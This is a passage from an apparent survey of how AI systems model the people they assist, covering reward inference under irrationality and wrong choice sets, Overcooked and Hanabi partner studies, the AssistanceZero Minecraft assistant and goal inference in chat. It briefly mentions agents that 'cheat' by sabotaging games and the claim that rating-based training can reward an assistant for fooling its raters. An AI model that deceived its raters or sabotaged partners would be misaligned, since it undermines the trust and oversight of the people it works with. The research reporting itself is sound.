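With plenty of data, the robot picks the goal under which its model best fits the person's actions. At the true goal, the model's fit falls short of perfect by D. The chosen goal fits at least as well, but no better than perfectly, so the two fits differ by at most D. If the fit drops steeply enough as the goal moves away from the best one, the chosen goal must therefore be close to the true goal. This version of the argument requires the second condition only for the robot's own model, which a designer can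 check. Hong and colleagues also impose it on the real person.

The first condition often fails, because people with different goals can behave identically. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and make it to keep that problem separate. The second condition seems natural for simple choices. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make them switch. But planning can break the rule even in a three-by-three grid. In their counterexample, the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, where θ is the unknown reward. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, so seeing someone go up suggests that θ is in one of those two ranges.

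Taken literally, the second condition also fails wherever the goal doesn't affect what the person does, because the curve is then flat. This is less serious than it sounds, since the proof uses only the average curve over the recorded actions. A more practical problem is that c can be tiny. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1, the bend is 0.25 when the options are equally good but only about 0.007 when one is better by 5. If differences that large are possible, the factor 2/c is about 300, and the guarantee may be too loose to be useful.

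The formula also bounds the squared error, so a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the distance between the goals. An improvement in the model that lowers this bound doesn't necessarily reduce the error itself, so the theorem is consistent with Milli and Dragan's example of a better predictor that makes worse inferences.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, better models of the human did lead to better inferences. They collected games of Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, from 10 people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a behaviour-cloning model on these games and treated it as the true human. As they moved the robot's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the clone, the error in inferring the pad's location fell. This is encouraging, but the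 unknown goal was a single number, and designers rarely have the real person's policy to guide changes to their model.

### A short-sighted person in a grid

*Human irrationality* simulates larger and more systematic errors. In one simulation, a person moves on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes. The person loses 10 points for falling into a hole, and each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. The grid also has two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4 points, and the robot has to infer their values from the person's route.

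Suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near one is worth either 1 or 0. A person who plans well takes a detour around the hole to the far reward in both cases, so a robot cannot learn the near reward's value from their route. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the near reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0, so a robot that knows how short-sighted they are can infer its value. However, when the near reward is worth 1, the short-sighted person collects 1 point instead of 4.

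Now suppose the person looks at most four steps ahead and doesn't notice the far reward. A simplified calculation, which ignores slips and distance, shows what happens if the robot gets this wrong. Each reward can be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there are 25 combinations, each with a probability of 4%. The far reward is actually worth 4 and the near one 1, and the person walks to the near one.

A robot with the correct model learns only that the near reward is worth something. That leaves 20 combinations, and the probability of the true one rises to 5%. A robot that models the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 assumes that they compared both rewards. Such a person would choose 1 point over 4 with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(3)), or about 4.7%, so the probability of the true combination falls to 0.4%, a tenth of what it was before the robot saw anything.

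In the two drafts discussed earlier, a robot that assumed the wrong β was overconfident but would find the right goal after observing enough choices. Here, more data makes the robot's inference worse, because every time the person walks to the near reward, the robot becomes surer that the far one isn't worth having. *Human irrationality* found the same danger in its full simulations, where wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality could leave the robot worse off than if it had ignored the person.

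A correctly modelled bias also helped inference outside the grid. In a driving simulation, a robot tried to infer how much a driver cared about speed, with four possible answers. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, they merged between two cars however much they cared about speed, so the robot learned almost nothing. Its log loss, a measure of error that starts at 1.386 when all four answers are equally likely, was 1.383. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the loss was 0.690, because a driver who cared enough about speed overtook by going off the road.

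Even a Boltzmann-rational person's slips can be informative. Someone who never errs will always take a prize over nothing, whether it is worth 1 or 3 to them. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 passes up the prize 27% of the time if it is worth 1 and 5% of the time if it is worth 3, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell how much they value it.

All the people in these simulations were computer programs. The paper's justification is that researchers can't give real people a chosen bias or observe their true reward functions. The robots that benefited from irrational behaviour were also given its exact type and strength. However, a rough model often worked better than the Boltzmann assumption. When a person was short-sighted, a robot that modelled them as short-sighted did better even if it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon instead of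 a steep discount on later rewards.

### Options the person never had

The short-sighted person's choice was reasonable given what they could see, and the robot went wrong by assuming they had seen more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies such mistakes about a person's choice set, the options they are choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

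Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots with different choice sets in grids that contained lava. They compared the robot's results with those of a robot that knew the person's real options. In most cases, being wrong about those options did not affect the result. The average loss was close to zero when the person could take the best route, and 0.228 when the robot's list contained all the person's routes plus a better one. It was 2.059 when the person lacked the best route and also had routes missing from the robot's list, but a few extreme cases, with losses of up to 24.7, account for much of that average.

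In those extreme cases, the robot can infer the opposite of what the person prefers. Suppose a person can choose only between two long routes through lava, and takes the slightly better one. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the person seems to have picked the worst option, so the robot infers that they like lava and long routes.

A wrong list can also be harmless on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, a robot that mistakes the first for the second loses exactly what it would gain by mistaking the second for the first. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero when both mistakes are equally likely. They suggest that designers err towards a longer list, because the robot's mistake is then more likely to be a milder kind. However, the peanut robot had the longer list and still drew the wrong conclusion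 about the shopper.

A robot may be able to notice some of its mistakes. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. If a push isn't a good way to achieve any of the goals the robot is considering, the robot treats it as less relevant and learns less from it. In a user study, this reduced unintended learning. But this method wouldn't help with the peanuts or the short-sighted walker, because in both cases the robot is considering a goal that explains the person's behaviour well.

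## Game partners that expect people to play as they do

In a cooperative game, both players know the goal, so the AI doesn't have to infer what its partner wants, but it must still predict what the partner will do next. An AI that has practised only with copies of itself learns to expect a partner who plays as it does. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well such an AI works with people in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

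### Why a wrong expectation costs more in cooperation

In this kind of practice, called self-play, the agent learns by reinforcement learning over many games with itself or its past versions. Self-play has produced agents that play very well against human experts at games such as Go, even though people's moves differ from those in the agents' training.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that this works because such games are competitive, and they illustrate the point with two small game trees. In each tree, the AI goes left or right, and then the human's choice settles the score. In the competitive tree, the human wants the AI's score to be low. The AI goes right because it expects to get 3, but the human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players want a high score. The AI goes left because it expects the human to choose the move worth 8, but the human makes a mistake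 and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

In both trees, the AI assumes that the human will make the best move. This is the worst case for an AI facing an opponent, so it will get at least the 3 it expects, but the best case for an AI with a partner, which will get at most 8. As a made-up example, suppose that going right in the cooperative tree guarantees 4. If the human makes the best move with probability p, going left is worth 8p + (1 − p) on average, which is more than 4 only when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. An AI that assumes that p is 1 will go left no matter how often its partners make mistakes.

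A partner can also disrupt the AI's plan without making a mistake. Cooperative games often allow many conventions, arbitrary ways of coordinating that work as long as both players follow them. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that trained together on the card game Hanabi and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. A person playing with one of these agents would have no way of knowing that.

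### Training with cloned cooks

In Carroll and colleagues' version of *Overcooked*, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps. The researchers built five kitchens that pose different problems. In Cramped Room, for example, the players easily bump into each other, while in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone.

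The researchers recorded people playing together, which gave them about 16 usable games per kitchen, and split the games in half. They used behaviour cloning on one half to build a human model for training the AI, and on the other half to build a separate model for testing it, so the AI was never tested with the partner it had trained with. The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same position.

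Carroll and colleagues trained the human-aware agent by reinforcement learning, with the training clone as its partner. In four of the kitchens, the agent began with self-play and switched to the clone gradually, because agents that practised only with a competent clone tended to let the clone do all the work. They compared this agent with one trained by self-play and one trained in a population of three agents that played with one another.

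The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far lower with the test clone, and they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The human-aware agent did better than both. The test clone's weaknesses explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained with that same clone scored much higher with it than the self-play agent did.

The self-play agents had become too specialized. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for its partner to deliver soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other one. In Coordination Ring, a loop-shaped kitchen, the agents usually expected everyone to walk in one direction for a given part of the task. People walk both ways, so they and the agent kept colliding until the people gave way.

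### When a human model makes things worse

Carroll and colleagues also tried planners, which search for a good sequence of moves instead of learning a policy. The search was slow, so they ran it in only two kitchens. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks and revised it after every step. It did well with a copy of itself but badly with the test clone, largely because it planned for a partner that moved much faster than people do.

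A planner that knew exactly how the test clone would act did better. But when a planner played with the test clone while assuming it was the training clone, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both clones came from recordings of the same kind of game, so the training clone was probably more like the test clone than it would have been like a real person.

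The loops arose partly because the researchers made every player act deterministically to keep the search manageable, so no random move could break a deadlock. The human-aware agent trained by reinforcement learning relied on the same imperfect clone and still did well with the test clone. This suggests that an inaccurate human model does the most damage when the AI relies on its predictions without allowing for error.

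### Sixty real partners

The researchers then recruited 60 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each played in all five kitchens with one of the three learned agents. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over them was statistically significant but smaller than with the test clone. In some cases, it and its human partner also outscored pairs of humans.

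This result excludes games in which participants ignored the task and mostly watched the AI or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = .06). The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well people and the AI cook together, but people who test a new partner's limits are users too, and neither clone modeled them.

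Carroll and colleagues suspect that the advantage shrank because people, unlike the clones, adapt to their partner. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when a person was blocking it, and people learned to move aside. Such adjustments helped the self-play agent most because it had the most awkward habits. The human-aware agent needed them less, and it hadn't learned to take advantage of them because its training partner never adapted.

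The human-aware agent may instead have succeeded because a clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner and so leads the agent into a wider range of situations. This variety might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the population-trained agent had the same problems, even though it should also have been more robust, but a population of three is small.

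*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) further supports this explanation. Its method, CoMeDi, uses no human data. It trains a series of conventions, each of which has to score well with itself but badly with the conventions already found. Agents can satisfy this rule by cheating. For example, a player can put a plate in an odd place and sabotage the game if its partner doesn't respond with the agreed move. To prevent this, CoMeDi also makes the agents continue games that began with a mixture of partners, and rewards them for doing well from there. An agent then can't infer from a missed signal that sabotage will be rewarded. Finally, a single agent learns from all the conventions.

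In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, this agent had an average score of 3.68, against 2.08 for a self-play agent. People who played with an expert human averaged 3.25. Sarkar and colleagues also classified the situations in these games by the convention they fitted best. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the convention that the self-play agent used, but nobody followed one convention all the time. The self-play agent may therefore have scored low more because it couldn't cope when people departed from its convention than because of which convention it used.

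### Partners who prefer tomato soup

Training with many conventions still assumes that everyone is trying to get the highest score. Fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, trains a pool of self-play agents, keeps some of their earlier, less skilled versions, and trains a final agent to work with all of them. These partners vary in convention and skill, but they all learned to maximize the game's own reward.

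*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a pool of other agents, can fail. In the paper's Distant Tomato kitchen, cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but tomatoes require more walking. All the agents in the pool learned to make only onion soup. When a person starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with that pool adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

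Their alternative, hidden-utility self-play, gives some of the training partners a private reward function:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Each φ records whether a particular event has just happened, such as someone picking up a tomato or serving a soup. Each weight w, which the program draws at random, sets how much this partner likes or dislikes that event. Suppose a partner's weights are 3 for putting a tomato in a pot, −3 for putting in an onion and 1 for serving a soup. A three-tomato soup is then worth 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 to this partner and a three-onion soup is worth 3 × (−3) + 1 = −8, regardless of what the team earns for them.

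For each set of weights, the program trains two agents together. One, the partner, pursues the private reward, and the other pursues the game's reward. The program discards partners that behave much like others, adds some that pursue the highest score, and trains the final agent with this mixed pool.

Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed way of playing has a private reward function that can account for it. This result is not very informative, because a reward of zero for everything makes every way of playing equally good. The method prepares an agent for real people only if the designer has listed the events that people care about.

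The benefit was largest with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots. In Distant Tomato, the new agent averaged 277.9 with this partner, while three agents trained only with partners that pursued the game's reward scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The researchers made sure the script differed from all the training partners, but they gave it exactly the kind of preference that the other agents lacked.

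They then tested the agents with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, clearly preferring the new one. They were then asked to score as highly as possible. The new agent had no real advantage in two simple onion-only kitchens, but did better in a third. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, it averaged 382.5 against 317 to 324 for the others, largely because it used the middle pot, which the other agents neglected.

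As expected, when volunteers played Distant Tomato, only the new agent correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already contained some. It did so 1.41 times per game on average. When people chose to make onion soup, the new agent scored 340, within the others' range of 325 to 344. Preparing for unusual preferences therefore lowered its score little, if at all, when people played the efficient way.

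### What the person thinks the AI is doing

The partners in that pool have different preferences, but the method's theory covers only people whose way of playing stays fixed. Real people watch the AI and adjust their plans to what it seems to be doing. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) include this adjustment in their model of human behavior in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*.

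In one example, a person and an AI have to put out a fire using a hydrant and an extinguisher, and each can fetch one. The hydrant is the tool closest to the person. If the AI assumes the person will go for it whatever the AI does, the AI has to take a long route to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching, the AI can head for the hydrant, and the person will see this and fetch the extinguisher instead, which puts the fire out faster.

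To predict what the person will conclude, the AI uses Bayes' rule:

B(g | moves) ∝ λ(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

B is how strongly the person believes the AI is heading for goal g, and λ(g) is how likely they thought this was at the start. Each π is how likely the person thinks it is that someone with goal g would make the move the person just saw. Suppose the goal is either a star or a triangle, and the person thinks a step upwards has a 60% chance if the goal is the star and a 20% chance if it is the triangle. If both goals seemed equally likely at first, one step upwards raises the person's belief in the star to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%.

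Yu and colleagues take the probabilities from a model trained to imitate real players, because they assume that people expect others to move as people do. In an eight-by-eight grid, this model predicted 79% of people's moves in games it had not seen, compared with 45% for the assumption that people take the shortest route.

The main test used the same grid. The person and the AI could each reach a star and a triangle, and they earned points only if both went to the same shape without colliding. Each of 400 workers played with one of five AIs. The belief-aware AI did best, significantly outperforming an AI trained with a clone that ignored its partner's intentions (p < 0.0001). It also beat the clone-trained AI in a simpler game with 300 workers, where each player moved in a separate grid. The clone-trained AI beat one trained by self-play in both games, as Carroll and colleagues' results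 would suggest, but in the main test it did not differ significantly from an AI trained by fictitious co-play without human data.

The belief-aware AI may have succeeded by making its goal obvious. In one layout from the main test, it began by moving upwards, which signalled that it wanted the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went to the star too. The self-play AI moved downwards, which didn't make its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people matched it. Clear signals seem to be important because people are poor at reading ordinary movements. In a separate experiment, they identified the goal of an AI that wasn't trying to be understood only 55 to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

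Signalling through moves helps only if the partner interprets them. In simulations of the main game, the belief-aware AI scored 0.77 with a simulated person who interpreted its moves, while the clone-trained AI scored 0.66. With a simulated person who ignored the AI's moves, the belief-aware AI scored 0.58 and the clone-trained AI 0.63. On these figures, the belief-aware AI is the better choice if more than about a third of people interpret its moves. In the simpler game, ignoring the AI's moves had a much larger effect, and the required share rises to about 85%. The belief-aware AI still outperformed the clone-trained AI with real people in that game, so most of them were probably paying attention to its moves, assuming the simulated people were roughly realistic.

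### Score and trust in Hanabi

These experiments mainly measured joint performance, but researchers have also used the card game Hanabi to study what people think of their partners. Players build five coloured piles in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see only their partner's cards and can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or number. A player who acts on a hint has to trust that their partner gave it for a sensible reason.

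In a 2021 study, Siu's group found that people preferred a rule-based Hanabi partner to a learned one, which left open whether people would ever prefer a learned partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) examined that question with 241 participants and eight agents. Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. They then rated each agent's teamwork on six statements. One was about trusting the agent to do the right thing, and the others included whether it was predictable and whether the participant understood its intentions.

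This time, the highest-rated agents included some trained with off-belief learning, a method that tries to avoid private conventions. The first version acts only on what the cards and hints reveal, without reading anything into its partner's habits. Each later version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it. The fourth version also scored highest of all the agents when paired with a copy of itself, at 24.2 out of 25, and scored nearly as high with separately trained agents of its own kind.

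Two other learned agents, Other-Play and Any-Play, played best with unfamiliar AIs, averaging about 16 points, while off-belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 15. Yet people gave Other-Play and Any-Play low ratings. An agent's success with a variety of AIs therefore doesn't guarantee that people will like playing with it, at least when those AIs are simply the ones researchers have already built.

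People's ratings of their partners were only weakly related to their team's score, even though participants were paid for their points. The correlation was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when Siu and colleagues left out an agent that played at random. Without that agent, the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

People seem to have reacted strongly to individual moves that looked foolish. The researchers gave them a button to mark questionable moves, and 43% of the card plays they marked involved cards already known to be unplayable. Agents that more often discarded cards they should have known were playable also had lower ratings. According to the paper, a one-percentage-point increase in such discards goes with a drop of 9 points on the 35-point rating scale. But apart from the random player, no agent made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves in games between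 AIs, so the estimate extends well beyond the data. It also rests on only seven agents, which differed in many other ways.

A newer Hanabi study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), gives a less favourable picture of a learned partner. In it, 94 students played with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, and rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. The average ratings were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based agent and 2.4 for the learned agent. The researchers told students whether their partner was human before they gave their ratings, which may have affected the comparison between people and AIs but can't explain the much larger gap between the two AIs.

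The learned agent had trained with only one partner, the rule-based agent in the same study. Attig and colleagues point out that agents trained this way tend to do well with their training partner and badly with anyone else. The study's result is better evidence against training with a single partner than against learned partners in general. Learned partners can be popular, as the off-belief agents were, and Siu and colleagues report that some of the best published results with people come from an agent that combined reinforcement learning with human data. They could not include that agent in their comparison because its developers had not released it.

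Score and opinion can also agree, as they did in Coordination Ring, where people scored highest with the CoMeDi agent and rated it best on every survey question. In that game, a partner who blocks the way loses the team points and also annoys the person. In Hanabi, a person may not be able to tell a clever move from a blunder, and the final score also depends on the deal and on their own play. This suggests that score and trust are more likely to diverge when people can't see how the AI's actions help. They can also diverge when the score leaves out something the person wants, as when volunteers in the tomato experiments preferred an agent that earned them no more points in the simpler kitchens.

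Human models trained on recorded games between people may not capture how a person changes strategy or makes less effort after losing trust in an AI, because, as Siu and colleagues note, those games probably don't show it. They suggest training AI partners to avoid moves that look irrational, or explaining such moves to people beforehand. An AI that avoids these moves could lose points when they are good, while explaining them would let the AI keep using them.

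## A building assistant and eight models of its user

The cooks in *Overcooked* both knew they were making soup, but many assistants have to work out what their partner wants while also predicting what the partner will do next. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built such an assistant for a version of the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan only they can see and the assistant tries to help. The researchers trained assistants with eight different models of the human and compared the results.

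### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows the goal, θ, on which the reward depends. A good pair of policies makes this number as large as possible:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁, R₂ and so on are the shared rewards at each step, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible goals and chance events. The person's policy, π_H, can depend on θ, but the assistant's policy, π_R, can depend only on what has happened so far. The delivery across the grass was a tiny assistance game with two possible goals. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier research mostly studied games with up to about ten possible goals, while their building game has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

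The assistant needs a human model to learn about the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the assistant's belief depends on the person's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely the observed action was under each possible goal. Suppose a wall should be either three or four blocks high, with equal probability. The assistant builds it four high, and the person breaks the top block. If people break an incorrect block 20% of the time and a correct one 1% of the time, the probability that the wall should be three high rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or 95%. If people are clumsier and break a correct block 10% of the time, the probability rises only to 67%.

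Even with a model of the human, finding the exact best policy is usually too hard. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistant and a person who play repeatedly. They give algorithms that guarantee, in the long run, about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the value of the best joint policies, and prove that guaranteeing more is computationally intractable. But they prescribe an algorithm for the person as well as the assistant, and real users won't follow one.

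### How AssistanceZero chooses an action

The building game uses an 11 by 10 by 10 grid in which each location holds one of ten block types, counting air. Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The plans come from houses that people built for *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019), which released 2,586 of them. The team gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal and loses 1 for each incorrect one. In the short term, placing or breaking a block is therefore worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

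Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, nearly everything the assistant built was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers changed its rewards and gave it extra hints, it contributed only about 7% of the house.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate exactly what a move leads to, but a building assistant knows neither which blocks are right nor what the person will do. AssistanceZero fills both gaps with predictions from a neural network that receives the history of the game so far:

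1. For every location in the grid, the network estimates the probability of each block type in the finished house. It also estimates the probability of each action the person might take next.
2. The search tries an assistant action, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, and works out what the grid would then look like.
3. It scores the two actions against the predicted house. If the network gives stone an 80% chance at some location, placing stone there scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
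4. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before. There the network estimates the reward still to come, and the search uses the total to update its average score for each action along the path.
5. After many such simulations (100 in training, 20 in tests), the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.

During training, a human model plays the person. The program has access to the true plan, so after each stretch of play it can correct the network's predictions about the house and the partner's actions. It also trains the network to choose the actions the search favored. The assistant has to learn what a broken block means from games in which the human model breaks blocks, because nobody programs in the calculation about the wall. If the human model broke blocks for the wrong reasons, the assistant would learn the wrong meaning.

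With a cloned human as its partner, the trained assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the partner placed or broke from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off the search during testing, so the network had learned to choose good actions without it.

### Eight models of a builder

Two of the eight human models simply maximize reward. The researchers trained one with PPO and a bonus for randomness, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational, and the other with AlphaZero.

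Three more are behaviour-cloning models. Five people played 18 recorded games, nine alone and nine with an experienced Minecraft player as their assistant. One model was trained on the solo games, one on the assisted games and one on both.

The last three use piKL, a method that Jacob's group published in 2022, to combine each clone with planning. piKL also searches through possible actions, and at each step it tries the one with the highest value of:

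Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average reward the search has found for action a, and P(a) is the probability the clone assigns to it. N is the total number of tries so far, and N(a) is the number of tries of action a. The larger c is, the more the search favors actions the clone would take over actions with high average reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues scored each model's predictions by cross entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the actions people took, so lower scores are better. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a score of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15%. The researchers also let each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its progress with that of real people.

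| Human model | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with assistant | House built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
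| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing models finished most of the house before people had built a quarter of it, and they predicted people's actions very badly. The PPO model's cross entropy was higher than the roughly 10 that uniform guessing among the game's more than 20,000 actions would give, so it must often have been confident that people would do something they didn't do. A house can be built in many sensible orders, and a model that has converged on one of them gives almost no probability to the others.

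The clones, by contrast, predict individual actions well, but even the best had built only 41% of the house when people had built 80%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding error, the known weakness of behaviour cloning. Suppose each of a clone's moves has a 2% chance of being one that no person would make. Its chance of getting through 50 moves without one is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. After the first such move, perhaps a block in an odd place, the half-built house no longer resembles the recordings, and more odd moves tend to follow. Cross entropy doesn't measure this, because every prediction in that test starts from a situation that a real person reached.

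Planning helps a piKL model recover in unfamiliar situations because its search can still identify which blocks are missing. The piKL model trained on all the games predicted people almost as well as the corresponding clone and built at close to human speed. The match in speed is partly due to tuning. After five minutes, the model had built 60% of the house with c at 10 and 36% with c at 50. The researchers chose 30, which gave 44%, compared with 42% for humans.

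### Choosing a training partner

The researchers then trained one assistant with each human model and tested every assistant with all eight. In most pairings, the human model completed at least as much of the house as it did alone and needed fewer actions. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximizing models did worst.

If the researchers had chosen by prediction accuracy alone, they would have picked the clone trained on all the games, which had the lowest cross entropy. It was not the best partner, probably because an assistant has to practise over whole games. A clone that gets lost offers little practice in finishing a house, and its aimless moves reveal little about the plan. Choosing by speed alone would have been worse, since speed favours the reward-maximizing models. Like self-play in *Overcooked*, practice with them does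 little to prepare an assistant for people's mistakes.

One weakness of this evidence is that all the test partners were models. Three of the eight used piKL, so an assistant trained with piKL often met a partner much like the one it had trained with. The piKL models also plan as if the other player will do nothing, a flaw that these tests could not reveal. A real person might leave the roof to an assistant that has started on it. A piKL model's planning can't produce this behavior, although the clone inside it may have learned some of it from the assisted games.

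### Sixteen people with a blueprint

For the remaining tests, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model of all the games. They compared it with an assistant that imitates people, trained in two stages like many language assistants. They first used 10,000 games played by a clone to train a network to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan. They then fine-tuned it on the actions of the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games.

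In simulation, the piKL human model placed or broke 245 blocks when it built alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. This test favoured AssistanceZero because it had been trained with the same model.

The researchers therefore ran a study with 16 people. Each participant had a different house to build, shown in the game as a transparent blueprint that no assistant could see. After a practice build, they built the house once alone, once with the imitation-trained assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human player. The order varied between participants so that practice would not favour one condition, and the researchers did not tell participants which assistant they had.

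Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided p < .05), although the paper shows the size of the reduction only in a plot. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues describe AssistanceZero both as nearly as helpful as the expert and as leaving a sizeable gap. The second description fits better, since 3.1 is only about 60% of the way from 1.7 to 4.0.

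In one recording published by Laidlaw and colleagues, a person outlined a foundation and the assistant dug out the inside. In another, the assistant had built the walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant began breaking the others. It had treated the correction as information about the whole wall. Participants specifically praised this ability to generalize from a correction. An email assistant has to decide whether to make the same kind of inference when someone deletes a sentence.

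The gap between the two AI assistants shows the value of practice. The imitation-trained assistant learned how a helper behaves from only nine games, whereas AssistanceZero practised helping for about 8 million steps of simulated play. But the study doesn't show how much the choice of human model mattered to real people, because none of them played with an assistant trained with a clone or a reward-maximizing model. All the recordings used for the human models also came from just five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before.

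Unlike in most work with an assistant, participants had a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted and could not change their minds. This made the task easier, because a broken block nearly always meant a wrong block or a slip. The survey asked whether the assistant was helpful and understood the participant's intentions, but it did not measure trust, and someone could find an assistant helpful and still check every block it places.

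Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to produce responses that people rate highly. They argue that such training can reward an assistant for fooling its raters, while in an assistance game the reward depends on the true goal. Their experiments do not test this claim, because none of the assistants was trained on ratings. They explain that raters would struggle to judge single actions in Minecraft, such as a step to the left. The advantage of assistance games also depends on the designers knowing the true goal during training. The researchers had the plan of every house, but nobody has a complete description of what a chat user wants.

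### From houses to language assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to chat by treating messages as actions and written task descriptions as hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when it is unsure. *Assistance with large language models* had already explored this ability, using a single clarifying question before each answer.

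Chat users' goals also change. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, then rules out dairy. The paper's system, GOOD, keeps a list of possible goals in plain language, adds and removes goals as the conversation continues, and has a language model compare them in pairs to find the most likely one. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, this ranking was right every time when the list included the correct answer. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, it was right 33% of the time, no better than simpler methods. As with the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts, a good way to choose between explanations is of little use if the right one is missing. In longer tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat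 assistants that didn't track goals, but the users were simulated and a language model gave the scores.

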